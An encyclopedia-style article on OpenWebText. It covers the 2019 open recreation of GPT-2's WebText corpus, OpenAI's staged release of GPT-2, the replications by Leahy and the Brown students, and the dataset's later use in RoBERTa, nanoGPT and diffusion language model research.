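# OpenWebText: the open recreation of GPT-2's training data

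## GPT-2, WebText and what OpenAI withheld in February 2019

OpenWebText is a public collection of about 8 million English web pages, some 40 gigabytes of text, for training language models. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then master's students in computer science at Brown University, released it in 2019. They modeled it on WebText, the collection OpenAI had used to train its language model GPT-2. OpenAI had described WebText in a paper but had not released the text. Gokaslan and Cohen needed a similar corpus because they wanted to replicate GPT-2, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

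### Next-token prediction and perplexity

GPT-2 assigns probabilities to text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, using a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They built the vocabulary by starting with the 256 possible byte values and merging sequences that often occur together, so a common word gets its own token and a rare word is split into pieces. Because all text on a computer consists of bytes, the model can assign a probability to any text.

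Given the tokens so far, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a text of n tokens is the product of the single steps:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is always the right answer. To generate text, a program picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats.

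Perplexity is the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage from a long stretch of context, GPT-2 brought the best published perplexity down from 99.8 to 8.6. (For such tests Radford and colleagues averaged over the test's own unit, such as a word, instead of over GPT-2's tokens.)

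GPT-2 reached that score without training on LAMBADA, and Radford and colleagues credited the variety of the training text as well as the size of the model. Web pages contain incidental demonstrations of many tasks, such as when a writer quotes a French phrase and then gives the English. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from WebText, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in what remained, yet GPT-2 could translate French into English, though much worse than the best systems of the time. Because the paper's scientific claim was partly about WebText, anyone who wanted to test it had reason to want the dataset.

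### How OpenAI built WebText

Most earlier language models had trained on a single kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. The obvious source of more varied text was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages many orders of magnitude larger than the language-modeling datasets then in use, but it had quality problems. Other researchers had complained of documents "whose content are mostly unintelligible", and OpenAI ran into similar problems in its first experiments. Those researchers had got their best results by using a small part of Common Crawl that resembled their target test. OpenAI did not want to copy this because it would have meant deciding in advance which tasks the model should be good at. Filtering an entire crawl by hand would have cost too much.

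OpenAI found pages through Reddit, a discussion site whose users post links and vote on them. It collected the pages behind all outbound links with at least 3 karma, a score roughly equal to upvotes minus downvotes. Radford and colleagues treated the score as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Three karma is a low threshold, and pages that appealed to Reddit's users were not necessarily accurate or well written. Still, a person had chosen nearly every page and a few others had approved it.

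There were 45 million such links, and OpenAI extracted the text from the pages with two existing programs, Dragnet and Newspaper. For GPT-2 it used a preliminary version of WebText that left out links created after December 2017. It removed duplicates. It also removed all Wikipedia pages, because many test sets draw on Wikipedia and overlap between training and test text would have made the results harder to interpret. After this and "some heuristic based cleaning", slightly more than 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 gigabytes.

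Radford and colleagues disclosed little about the cleaning beyond those four quoted words. They did not state how similar two pages had to be to count as duplicates, or whether they set a minimum page length. The research group EleutherAI calls the cleaning "undisclosed" in *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for OpenWebText2, a later and larger successor to OpenWebText. An outsider could use the published method to collect the links but would then have to guess which pages OpenAI had removed.

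### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained four models of different sizes. It released the paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the three larger models, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The uses it feared included misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organization was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

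All of this concerns what a trained model can write. OpenAI gave no separate reason for withholding the dataset, which it named in the same sentence as the training code and the model weights (the trained parameters). It may have withheld the dataset because anyone who has the corpus and the training code needs only computing power to produce the model, but OpenAI did not make that argument, and other motives are possible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, observed at the time that private laboratories in general already have an incentive to hold back datasets and code that may contain proprietary information.

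Later accounts were more definite than OpenAI's announcement, which called the decision an experiment and said OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Within a day, Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, reported in The Independent that OpenAI thought its software too dangerous to make public. Brown University wrote in 2023 that OpenAI had considered the data too risky to release.

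Withholding the dataset also hindered research, more than withholding the models did. Radford and colleagues had checked whether GPT-2's good scores came from test material already in WebText. They searched for eight-word sequences that occurred in both and found that common test sets overlapped with WebText by 1 to 6 percent, which gave the model a small but consistent advantage. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat this check without the corpus.

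### The staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again after six months. In May it updated the original post to introduce the term "staged release", which meant publishing the models one at a time, from small to large, and studying the effects after each step. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), gives the dates.

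| 2019 | Parameters | Figure first given | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Output of all four models; a sample of WebText |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report; a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1,542 million | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

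The two columns of figures describe the same models. OpenAI initially miscounted the parameters, as it later explained in its code repository, so older writing calls the two smallest models 117M and 345M.

OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train a model of that size. To justify releasing the full model, it relied on a survey by researchers at Cornell University, who had asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI judged the last increase small enough to favor release, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums, where they saw people discuss misuse but found no large-scale attempts at it. They acknowledged that this method could miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

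OpenAI never set a staged release schedule for WebText. In May it published a sample of 250,000 documents, about 3 percent of the dataset's 8 million, to help researchers tell human writing from GPT-2's. The sample came from WebText's test set, which OpenAI had not used for training. OpenAI also published a list of the 1,000 most frequent web domains and gave an address people could write to if they wanted their work removed from WebText. By November outsiders could download every GPT-2 model, but not the training text.

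### The first arguments for and against

OpenAI conceded in its February post that some researchers could reproduce and publish the work. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organizations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. The dispute was over who would benefit from a delay of some months, and how much.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made the fullest outside case for withholding the full model in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Someone had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with false comments on internet regulation, and the fraud was easy to spot because the comments used almost the same wording. A model like GPT-2 could write any number of short comments, each one different. GPT-2 tended to lose coherence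 in longer passages, but that would hardly matter in a two-sentence comment. Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within months anyway, but thought the delay would still be useful to lawmakers. He suggested giving the model to some nonprofit institutions under contract.

Zelikman was replying to Hugh Zhang, an editor at the same magazine, whose article in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), had argued for releasing the model. Zhang argued that knowing about a destructive technology such as nuclear weapons doesn't protect people from it, whereas a deceptive one such as a doctored photograph loses most of its power once people know that photographs can be doctored. He concluded that the best defense against machine-written text was to let everyone see what the model could do. He also thought openness was necessary for checking researchers' claims, though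 he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. Zelikman doubted the comparison with photographs because online pictures mostly support claims that people make in words. If readers can no longer assume that a person wrote the words, he argued, they may have to give up anonymity or retreat into small circles of people they already trust.

EFF objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists and published a list of dangers, without a rigorous risk assessment and without giving independent researchers the means to make one. It had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for keeping a flaw quiet until the software's maker has repaired it, then publishing it. EFF argued that no maker could repair society's exposure to fake text, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. It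 wanted at least academics to have full access. OpenAI addressed part of this criticism in May, when it announced the staged release and began to share the larger models with selected partners.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimates the cost of copying GPT-2, which bears on both positions. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, started from OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed eighty processors for a month, at a rental price of about $50,000, and doubled the figure to allow for trial and error. A government that wanted to sway a foreign election could easily pay $100,000, but many of the small organizations that might study the technology or build defenses against it could not. Anima Anandkumar, then director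 of machine-learning research at Nvidia, similarly argued in a debate reported by VentureBeat that secrecy hurt students and poorly funded academics and did little to stop malicious copying. Howard saw value in a few months' warning and ended undecided.

On these figures, the delay hindered people with little money, both spammers and students. Solaiman and colleagues made a similar point in November, writing that the staged release would mainly affect low- and mid-level malicious actors. OpenAI's case therefore depended on how much harm such people would have done with an early copy, and nobody had a good estimate of that. Opinion divided largely by profession. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine-learning researchers had suspected a bid for publicity and resented the obstacle to replication, while people in AI policy had mostly welcomed the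 attempt to set a norm.

Hardly anyone argued about WebText specifically. Howard's estimate included some extra time and money for collecting the data, but he did not consider the missing corpus a serious barrier, since OpenAI had already "described how to create the necessary dataset".

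## How the corpus was rebuilt and used to replicate GPT-2 in 2019

Programmers soon began rebuilding WebText from OpenAI's description. On February 18, 2019, four days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two GitHub users each opened a repository called "openwebtext", according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Both held programs for collecting the pages, not the pages themselves. One of the users, jcpeterson, took the links from the files of Pushshift, a Reddit archive, because that was faster than querying Reddit. The other borrowed jcpeterson's code for downloading the pages. A third programmer added a link collector in March.

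Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues modified an "openwebtext" scraper by a user called eukaryote31, whom they credit in *OpenGPT-2*, the August 2019 post that announced their model. This scraper appears to be the one with the borrowed download code. The name still causes confusion, because anyone could run a scraper and call the result OpenWebText. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020), for example, analyzes an "OpenWebText" of about 8.65 million texts, while Gokaslan and Cohen's has 8.01 million, so the two are probably different collections.

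### From Reddit links to 8,013,769 documents

Gokaslan and Cohen took the links from posts with "more than 3 up-votes" in Pushshift's Reddit archive. Read literally, this excludes posts with exactly 3, which OpenAI's rule of at least 3 karma included. But they presented the step as the same one OpenAI had taken, so the wording may just be loose.

They dropped repeated links and links to files unlikely to contain usable text, such as videos, PDFs and style sheets. Like OpenAI, they left out Wikipedia. They then shuffled the links and divided them among several machines, which downloaded the pages in parallel, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "openwebtext"*.

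Gokaslan and Cohen extracted the article from each downloaded page, leaving out menus, advertisements and code, with Newspaper, one of the two extraction programs that OpenAI had used. They then identified the language of each text with the fastText classifier and kept only English. After removing near-duplicates, they deleted every document with fewer than 128 tokens, because they had found short documents less coherent.

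This left 8,013,769 documents and 39.8 gigabytes of text, almost exactly the size of WebText.

### Removing near-duplicates

The same news agency story can appear on dozens of sites with a different headline or a few changed words. A search for exact copies would miss these near-duplicates, so Gokaslan and Cohen compared documents by their 5-grams, or runs of five words, and removed those with a similarity above 0.5.

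They did not name the measure of similarity. It was probably the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of 5-grams that two documents share by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two documents have 100 distinct 5-grams each and share 70. Together they have 100 + 100 − 70 = 130 distinct 5-grams, and the similarity is 70/130, or 0.54. One of the documents goes. If they share only 60, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43, and both stay. (Real documents this short would mostly fall to the 128-token rule anyway, but the proportions are the same for long ones.)

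Two documents of equal length meet the threshold if they share two-thirds of their 5-grams. Changing one word alters up to five 5-grams, so a copy goes undetected if about one word in fifteen is changed, evenly spread. A short text pasted whole into a much longer page also goes undetected. If all 100 of its 5-grams occur among the longer page's 250, the similarity is only 0.4.

Comparing every pair of documents was impractical because 8 million documents form about 32 trillion pairs. Gokaslan and Cohen used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts documents into groups so that similar ones probably land together and only documents in the same group need comparing. According to the OpenWebText2 documentation, they used a technique called MinHash, which turns each 5-gram of a document into an effectively random number and keeps the smallest. The chance that two documents have the same smallest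 number equals their Jaccard similarity, so a program can repeat this with many different numberings and estimate the similarity from the share of matches. The use of MinHash is the main reason to think that they measured Jaccard similarity.

### Known differences from WebText

| | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit score | At least 3 karma | "More than 3 up-votes" |
| Text extraction | Dragnet and Newspaper | Newspaper |
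| Near-duplicates | Method undisclosed | Removed above 0.5 similarity on 5-grams |
| Shortest document | Undisclosed; 40 tokens in the public sample | 128 tokens |
| Longest document | Undisclosed; 1,024 tokens in the public sample | No limit |

The two token counts for the shortest document are not quite comparable, because Gokaslan and colleagues measured the WebText sample in GPT-2's tokens, which include pieces of words, and their own documents with a different tokenizer. They could not have used the sample to set their rules, because they released their corpus before OpenAI published the sample. According to Ecosyste.ms, the GitHub repository for their corpus page dates from April 29, 2019, and OpenAI's repository for the sample from May 3. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote to the GPT-2 paper's authors several times for details about the model and its evaluation, but did not get them.

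The 1,024-token maximum almost certainly applies only to the sample. If it applied to all of WebText, the difference would be large, since OpenWebText would contain long articles of a kind that GPT-2 never saw whole. But WebText is too big for that limit. DagsHub's *openwebtext dataset* reports about 9.04 billion tokens for OpenWebText, or some 1,130 per document and 4.4 bytes per token. At the same rate, WebText's 40 gigabytes would come to about 9.1 billion tokens, while slightly more than 8 million documents of 1,024 tokens each would hold only about 8.2 billion. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and OpenAI published the sample alongside GPT-2's output for comparison, so it probably cut the human texts to the same length. The 40-token minimum may come from OpenAI's cleaning of WebText. If so, WebText included many short pages that Gokaslan and Cohen threw out.

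The two collections have nearly equal totals but don't necessarily contain the same pages. Gokaslan and Cohen downloaded theirs later, when some of the older links must have stopped working. Researchers have since measured the overlap directly, but in 2019 the only available test was to train a model on the new corpus and compare it with GPT-2.

### Connor Leahy's replication

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had already tried to copy the full model using his own scrape. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a post of June 6, 2019, he announced that he had trained a model of GPT-2's full size and would publish it on July 1 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

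Leahy had spent €600 to €800 of his own money and about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May. He used Newspaper alone to extract his training text and took newer Reddit links than OpenAI had. He discarded only texts shorter than about 20 tokens, but drew 70 percent of the input from texts of at least 512 tokens.

Computing was the expensive part, and Leahy got it free from Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, which gives researchers access to Google's own machine-learning chips, called TPUs. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews, Leahy's first allotment had too little memory for the full model, and he had more or less given up. When Google's staff asked for feedback on the hardware, he mentioned what he was trying to do, and they offered him a far larger machine. Leahy put the value of the computing at about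 $43,000.

Leahy told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as "a big entity that's hoarding information", and that the sense that GPT-2 was dangerous had made copying it more attractive. OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, and some of the GPT-2 paper's authors spoke with him within a day of his email. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples from Russian disinformation campaigns. Leahy now took the dangers more seriously but still planned to publish.

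Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make very capable AI safe, then changed Leahy's mind with a different argument. Shlegeris saw the staged release as an early attempt to establish a norm that a laboratory may take its time when it is unsure whether a system is safe. He did not think that releasing Leahy's model would do much harm, but he thought the norm would matter when someone built a really dangerous system. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become known as the first person to break the norm, and on June 13 he announced that he would not release the model.

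Leahy's model was much weaker than he had thought. In *Addendum*, published the same day, he admitted that he had let training and test data mix and had misunderstood some of his measurements. Corrected figures, obtained with OpenAI's help, put the model's perplexity on LAMBADA at 109.47, against 8.63 for GPT-2. On WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles, it was 43.79 against 18.67, and on the Penn Treebank, mostly newspaper text, 202.29 against 36.51. Leahy doubted that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Withholding it was therefore largely symbolic, though he thought others might have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and his argument about norms didn't depend on its quality. His code repository eventually listed a "1.5B" model among its downloads, according to SourcePulse's *GPT2 by ConnorJL*.

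### OpenGPT-2

Gokaslan and Cohen published OpenGPT-2 on August 22, 2019, with their Brown colleagues Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the one GPT-2 model that OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI had just remarked that nobody had yet released a model of that size publicly.

The Brown students had an advantage over Leahy because they could start from the training code for Grover, a model of GPT-2's type that writes and detects fake news articles. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had presented Grover in May and published its code. Gokaslan and colleagues adapted the code to GPT-2's training objective and kept most of Grover's settings, such as those that control how fast the model learns.

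The students estimated that the computing for one training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Google donated the computing. The students' application through the program's website failed, but somebody at Brown knew the head of the program, who agreed to help and asked them to release the model quietly after the attention Leahy had drawn. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to see papers that depended on its TPUs. Training code has to suit a particular kind of chip, so people who built on such work would probably stay with Google's chips rather than move to Nvidia's.

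The first version of the post gave the cost as $500,000, roughly the value of all the computing the project used. Gokaslan considered most of that computing wasted. The students had trained ten models, varying the dataset and other things, and the first was the best. They removed the figure after a reader objected that "you can too", in the post's title, applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare. Gokaslan thought that someone who ran no experiments and could wait more than a month might replicate GPT-2 for under $10,000.

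Gokaslan and colleagues reported "similar perplexities over most datasets" to GPT-2's. Shevlane summarizes their figures more exactly, saying that OpenGPT-2 was generally slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter model. This was good evidence that OpenWebText could stand in for WebText. But the training code also differed and could explain the small gap, so the effect of the different data remained unclear. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts existing text, and the students provided samples of OpenGPT-2's writing but did not systematically compare it with GPT-2's.

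### Whether easy replication made withholding pointless

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing. One was that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, but "two masters students, with no prior experience in language modeling" had copied it. They argued that many other people could do the same, so an attacker might have the full model before the researchers who wanted to defend against it.

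Leahy's attempt suggests that this was harder than it sounded. He too was new to the field, and he had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had read the paper carefully, yet his model came out many times worse. In his addendum he believed he had found the faults and could fix them easily. But in the instructions for his code, which survive in a copy on GitHub, he admits that it never reached GPT-2's full performance and that he did not know why. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead author, was more generous, telling Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more data, time and money. By August a newcomer could copy GPT-2 with the help of Grover's code and a sponsor, but this had been considerably harder in the spring, with only OpenAI's paper and partial code to work from.

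OpenAI had planned for some copying from the start. In August it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Some groups held back deliberately. Hugging Face, then a developer of conversational software, said it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought they exaggerated the danger of fake news. Shevlane estimates that the staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months, and calls it a partial success.

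Such restraint works only until one capable group declines to join in. It also doesn't stop an attacker from training a copy in secret, which was what worried the Brown students. Solaiman and colleagues conceded much of this in November, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller models. The students had shown that the delay could not last, but not how much harm it had prevented.

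### Open models as a defense

The students' other reason for releasing their model was that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. They relied on work by Zellers and colleagues, whose largest Grover model recognized the output of Grover models with 92 percent accuracy. If the generator is also the best detector, withholding it makes it harder for people to defend against machine-written text.

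OpenAI's own experiments, however, suggested that detecting GPT-2's text didn't require access to the model. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector from RoBERTa, a Facebook model made to analyze text rather than write it, and trained it on samples of GPT-2's writing that OpenAI had made public in May. The detector identified the full GPT-2's text with about 95 percent accuracy, and RoBERTa did better at this than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity. Facebook had trained RoBERTa partly on OpenWebText, so the students' corpus may have helped detection more than their model did. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that open models had some value for defense, but pointed out that releasing them also makes misuse possible.

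An accuracy of 95 percent was also too low. A detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 of a million human-written comments on a site. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent, and noted that attackers could lower a detector's accuracy by fine-tuning the model (training it further on text they chose). The students' argument therefore has some force, because outsiders could not freely study fine-tuned versions of the full model without having the model. OpenAI had given access to four partner institutions, and everyone else depended on what it chose to publish. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said the purpose was to help people detect GPT-2's output.

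### Influence on OpenAI's decision

Solaiman and colleagues mentioned both student projects in the November report, which said that Leahy had chosen not to publish and that the Brown group had published partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August but said that it had "continued with our original staged release plan" to give the field a complete test case. It did not present the final release as a response to either project. This fits its August announcement that it expected to release the full model within a few months unless it found signs of serious misuse.

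An OpenAI employee, speaking under a pseudonym, gave Shevlane a somewhat different account, admitting that the spread of models like GPT-2 had contributed to the decision. The two accounts are compatible, since the August plan had set no date. OpenGPT-2's influence on the decision is impossible to isolate. In September the software company Salesforce had published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose output was easier to steer than GPT-2's, and the Grover team had released its largest model because several other large models were already public.

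## From replication project to standard research dataset, 2019 to 2026

Facebook's researchers were using OpenWebText a month before Gokaslan and Cohen published OpenGPT-2. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained Google's model BERT with more text and computing. To train a model of this type, a program selects 15 percent of the tokens in a passage and hides most of them, and the model learns by guessing what they were.

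BERT was originally trained on 16 gigabytes of text from books and Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues gathered over 160 gigabytes, of which OpenWebText supplied 38, just under a quarter. Another 76 gigabytes were news articles, and 31 were story-like web pages.

The extra text improved RoBERTa's scores slightly. With training fixed at 100,000 steps, the larger collection raised accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 89.0 to 89.3 percent, and the score on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 from 87.3 to 87.7. Training five times as long on the larger collection raised the two scores to 90.2 and 89.4. These gains were bigger than those from adding the text, but Liu and colleagues did not report an equally long run on the original 16 gigabytes, so the larger collection may have contributed to them too. They also acknowledged that their experiments did not separate the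 effects of size and variety. Because they never added OpenWebText alone, its own contribution to RoBERTa is unknown.

### OpenWebText2 and The Pile

In 2020, EleutherAI extended the Reddit method with OpenWebText2, which covers all Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020. According to the project's documentation, it contains 17,103,059 documents, about twice as many as OpenWebText, and 65.86 gigabytes of text. EleutherAI kept only pages with a combined Reddit score of at least 3 and deleted near-duplicates, which reduced the collection by three-quarters. It also published the 69.5 million pages it had before these steps, with only repeated links removed, so researchers can apply a different score threshold, which they cannot do with OpenWebText. Each document includes several of Reddit's original data fields.

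OpenWebText2, a collection of Reddit-linked pages, made up less than a tenth of The Pile, EleutherAI's dataset of about 800 gigabytes for training larger models. Connor Leahy, whose 2019 copy of GPT-2 had not matched the original, was one of The Pile's authors. The older and smaller OpenWebText remained in use.

### The download surge of 2023

Gokaslan and Cohen at first distributed their corpus through Google Drive and did not track downloads. After it appeared on Hugging Face, which hosts open datasets, downloads reached about 1.2 million in February 2023. Brown University reported that OpenWebText was the most downloaded of the site's 20,000 datasets from February into April. Downloads then settled near 500,000 a month. Gokaslan called it "a de facto industry standard".

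A June 2026 copy of the *OpenWebText* entry in an index of machine-learning papers lists a much lower figure, 72,481 Hugging Face downloads. The entry does not specify a period, but Hugging Face normally displays downloads for the past month. If the figure is monthly, downloads have fallen by more than 90% from their peak. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, however, because an automated script can fetch the same dataset many times, and a laboratory that keeps its own copy need not download it again.

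Brown University's account links the surge to excitement about chatbots. Karpathy's *nanoGPT* (2022), a popular and compact teaching program for training GPT-2-type models, may also have contributed. It lets users download OpenWebText from Hugging Face and prepare it with one command. Its instructions date from late December 2022, a few weeks before the peak.

### nanoGPT and the gap between the two corpora

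Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote nanoGPT to be easy to read and change. The training loop and the model are about 300 lines each. The program trains a copy of the smallest GPT-2 on OpenWebText in about four days, using one machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors.

Karpathy also ran OpenAI's released models on OpenWebText and reported their loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. He tested them on text held back from training, about 4.4 million tokens according to DagsHub.

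| Model | Loss on OpenWebText | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 3.12 | 22.6 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 2.84 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, 774 million ("Large") | 2.67 | 14.4 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2.54 | 12.7 |
| GPT-2, 124 million, after fine-tuning on OpenWebText | about 2.85 | 17.3 |

Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 model on OpenWebText lowered its loss by about 0.27, to about 2.85. This was as large an improvement as switching to the next larger GPT-2 model without fine-tuning. Karpathy attributed the improvement to a "domain gap" between WebText and OpenWebText. His own model, trained on OpenWebText from the start, also reached a loss of about 2.85.

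This comparison is cleaner than the one between OpenGPT-2 and GPT-2 because only the text changes, whereas those two models also differed in their training code. The gap could come from how each corpus's text-extraction program treats headings, line breaks and leftover menus, which a model also has to learn, rather than from a difference in subject matter. Some of the improvement could also come from the further training itself. Only OpenAI can check this, by continuing to train GPT-2 on WebText for the same time.

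In November 2025 Karpathy described his nanoGPT repository as "very old and deprecated" and recommended his newer program nanochat, according to a guide also titled *nanoGPT*. The best-known contest to grow out of his work uses FineWeb, a much larger corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, instead of OpenWebText. Participants try to train a small model to a fixed loss on FineWeb as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT* gives the record as about 3 minutes.

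### Why small-model research kept it

OpenWebText has remained common in research on new kinds of language model, where first tests typically use models with about 150 million parameters. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generative Frontiers* that researchers use it because its roughly 9 billion tokens are near the limit of what an academic group can afford to train on, yet varied enough to resemble the text behind larger models. It is also close to GPT-2's own training data, which makes GPT-2 a convenient standard of comparison. This similarity also makes it useful to people who study GPT-2's internal workings and need text like its training data.

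The usual alternative, LM1B, has about 1 billion tokens of news. It was built in 2013 to test prediction within single sentences, so its sentences are shuffled. Because it contains no intact paragraphs, a model trained on it cannot learn to write them.

Even people without an institution could use OpenWebText. *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2* describes how a 17-year-old trained a 124-million-parameter model on it in the spring of 2020, with a week's free use of a large machine from the Google program that had also helped Leahy and the Brown students. *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)* reports a perplexity of 21 after a run of about 20 hours, with an eighth as many steps as the student believed OpenAI had used. The student put the perplexity of OpenAI's model at 17. Karpathy's measurements suggest that a GPT-2 of that size reaches 17 after training on OpenWebText,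 and that the released model does worse.

Training on a small corpus can still take a lot of compute, since researchers can go through it many times. In *Simplex Diffusion Models*, Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues (2026) trained for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 524 billion tokens, or about 58 passes through OpenWebText. A first test may need much less training. Pynadath and colleagues found that three models generated text almost as good after 50,000 steps as after a million, at least by the field's usual measures.

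### Diffusion language models

Those three models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, are diffusion language models. Developers of such models have made OpenWebText their standard training set. An autoregressive model such as GPT-2 generates one token at a time, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps. A diffusion model starts from a sequence of noise and refines many positions at each step, so it can in principle finish in far fewer steps, though maintaining quality is difficult.

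In a masked diffusion model such as MDLM, the noise consists of blanks. During training, a program blanks out part of a real text and the model learns to predict the missing tokens. To write, the model starts with only blanks and fills them in over several steps, usually without changing a token once it is in place. A uniform diffusion model such as Duo uses random tokens instead of blanks and can revise the same position repeatedly. Gokaslan, one of OpenWebText's creators, co-authored the papers that introduced MDLM and Duo, and so helped establish the dataset in research on diffusion language models.

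These models are hard to compare by perplexity, which requires the exact probability that a model assigns to a real text. An autoregressive model calculates that probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its individual steps. A diffusion model can produce the same text by an enormous number of routes, and the exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them.

Researchers can calculate an upper bound on the true perplexity. In *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots*, Zekri, Uscidda and colleagues (2026) trained models on OpenWebText and compared perplexities on other collections, including LM1B, the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia articles. They reported beating autoregressive models for the first time at this scale. But as Pynadath and colleagues point out, the gap between the bound and the true perplexity varies with the model's design, so one diffusion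 model can look better than another only because its bound is tighter.

### Generative perplexity

Most researchers therefore use generative perplexity, a measure of how well a second, fixed model predicts text written by the model under test. The formula is the same as for ordinary perplexity, which measures how well the model under test predicts human writing, except that the exponent is averaged over many generated texts.

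The scorer is usually GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. It is free and takes little compute to run, and because it was trained on WebText, it should assign high probability to the kind of text a model trained on OpenWebText should generate. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 predicts OpenWebText better, but results are comparable only if everyone uses the same scorer.

A low score can nevertheless have two quite different causes. Pynadath and colleagues separate them with a standard identity from information theory:

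generative perplexity = exp( KL + H )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's distribution of texts is from the scorer's, and is zero if the two are the same. H, the generator's entropy, measures how varied its texts are. Both are averages per token. A generator can improve its score by matching the scorer's distribution more closely, which lowers KL, or just by producing less varied text, which lowers H.

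The score depends exponentially on entropy, so small changes in variety affect it a lot. If a model scores 40 and its entropy falls by 0.3 while KL stays the same, its score is multiplied by exp(−0.3), about 0.74, and drops to about 30. The model appears a quarter better although it is no closer to the scorer.

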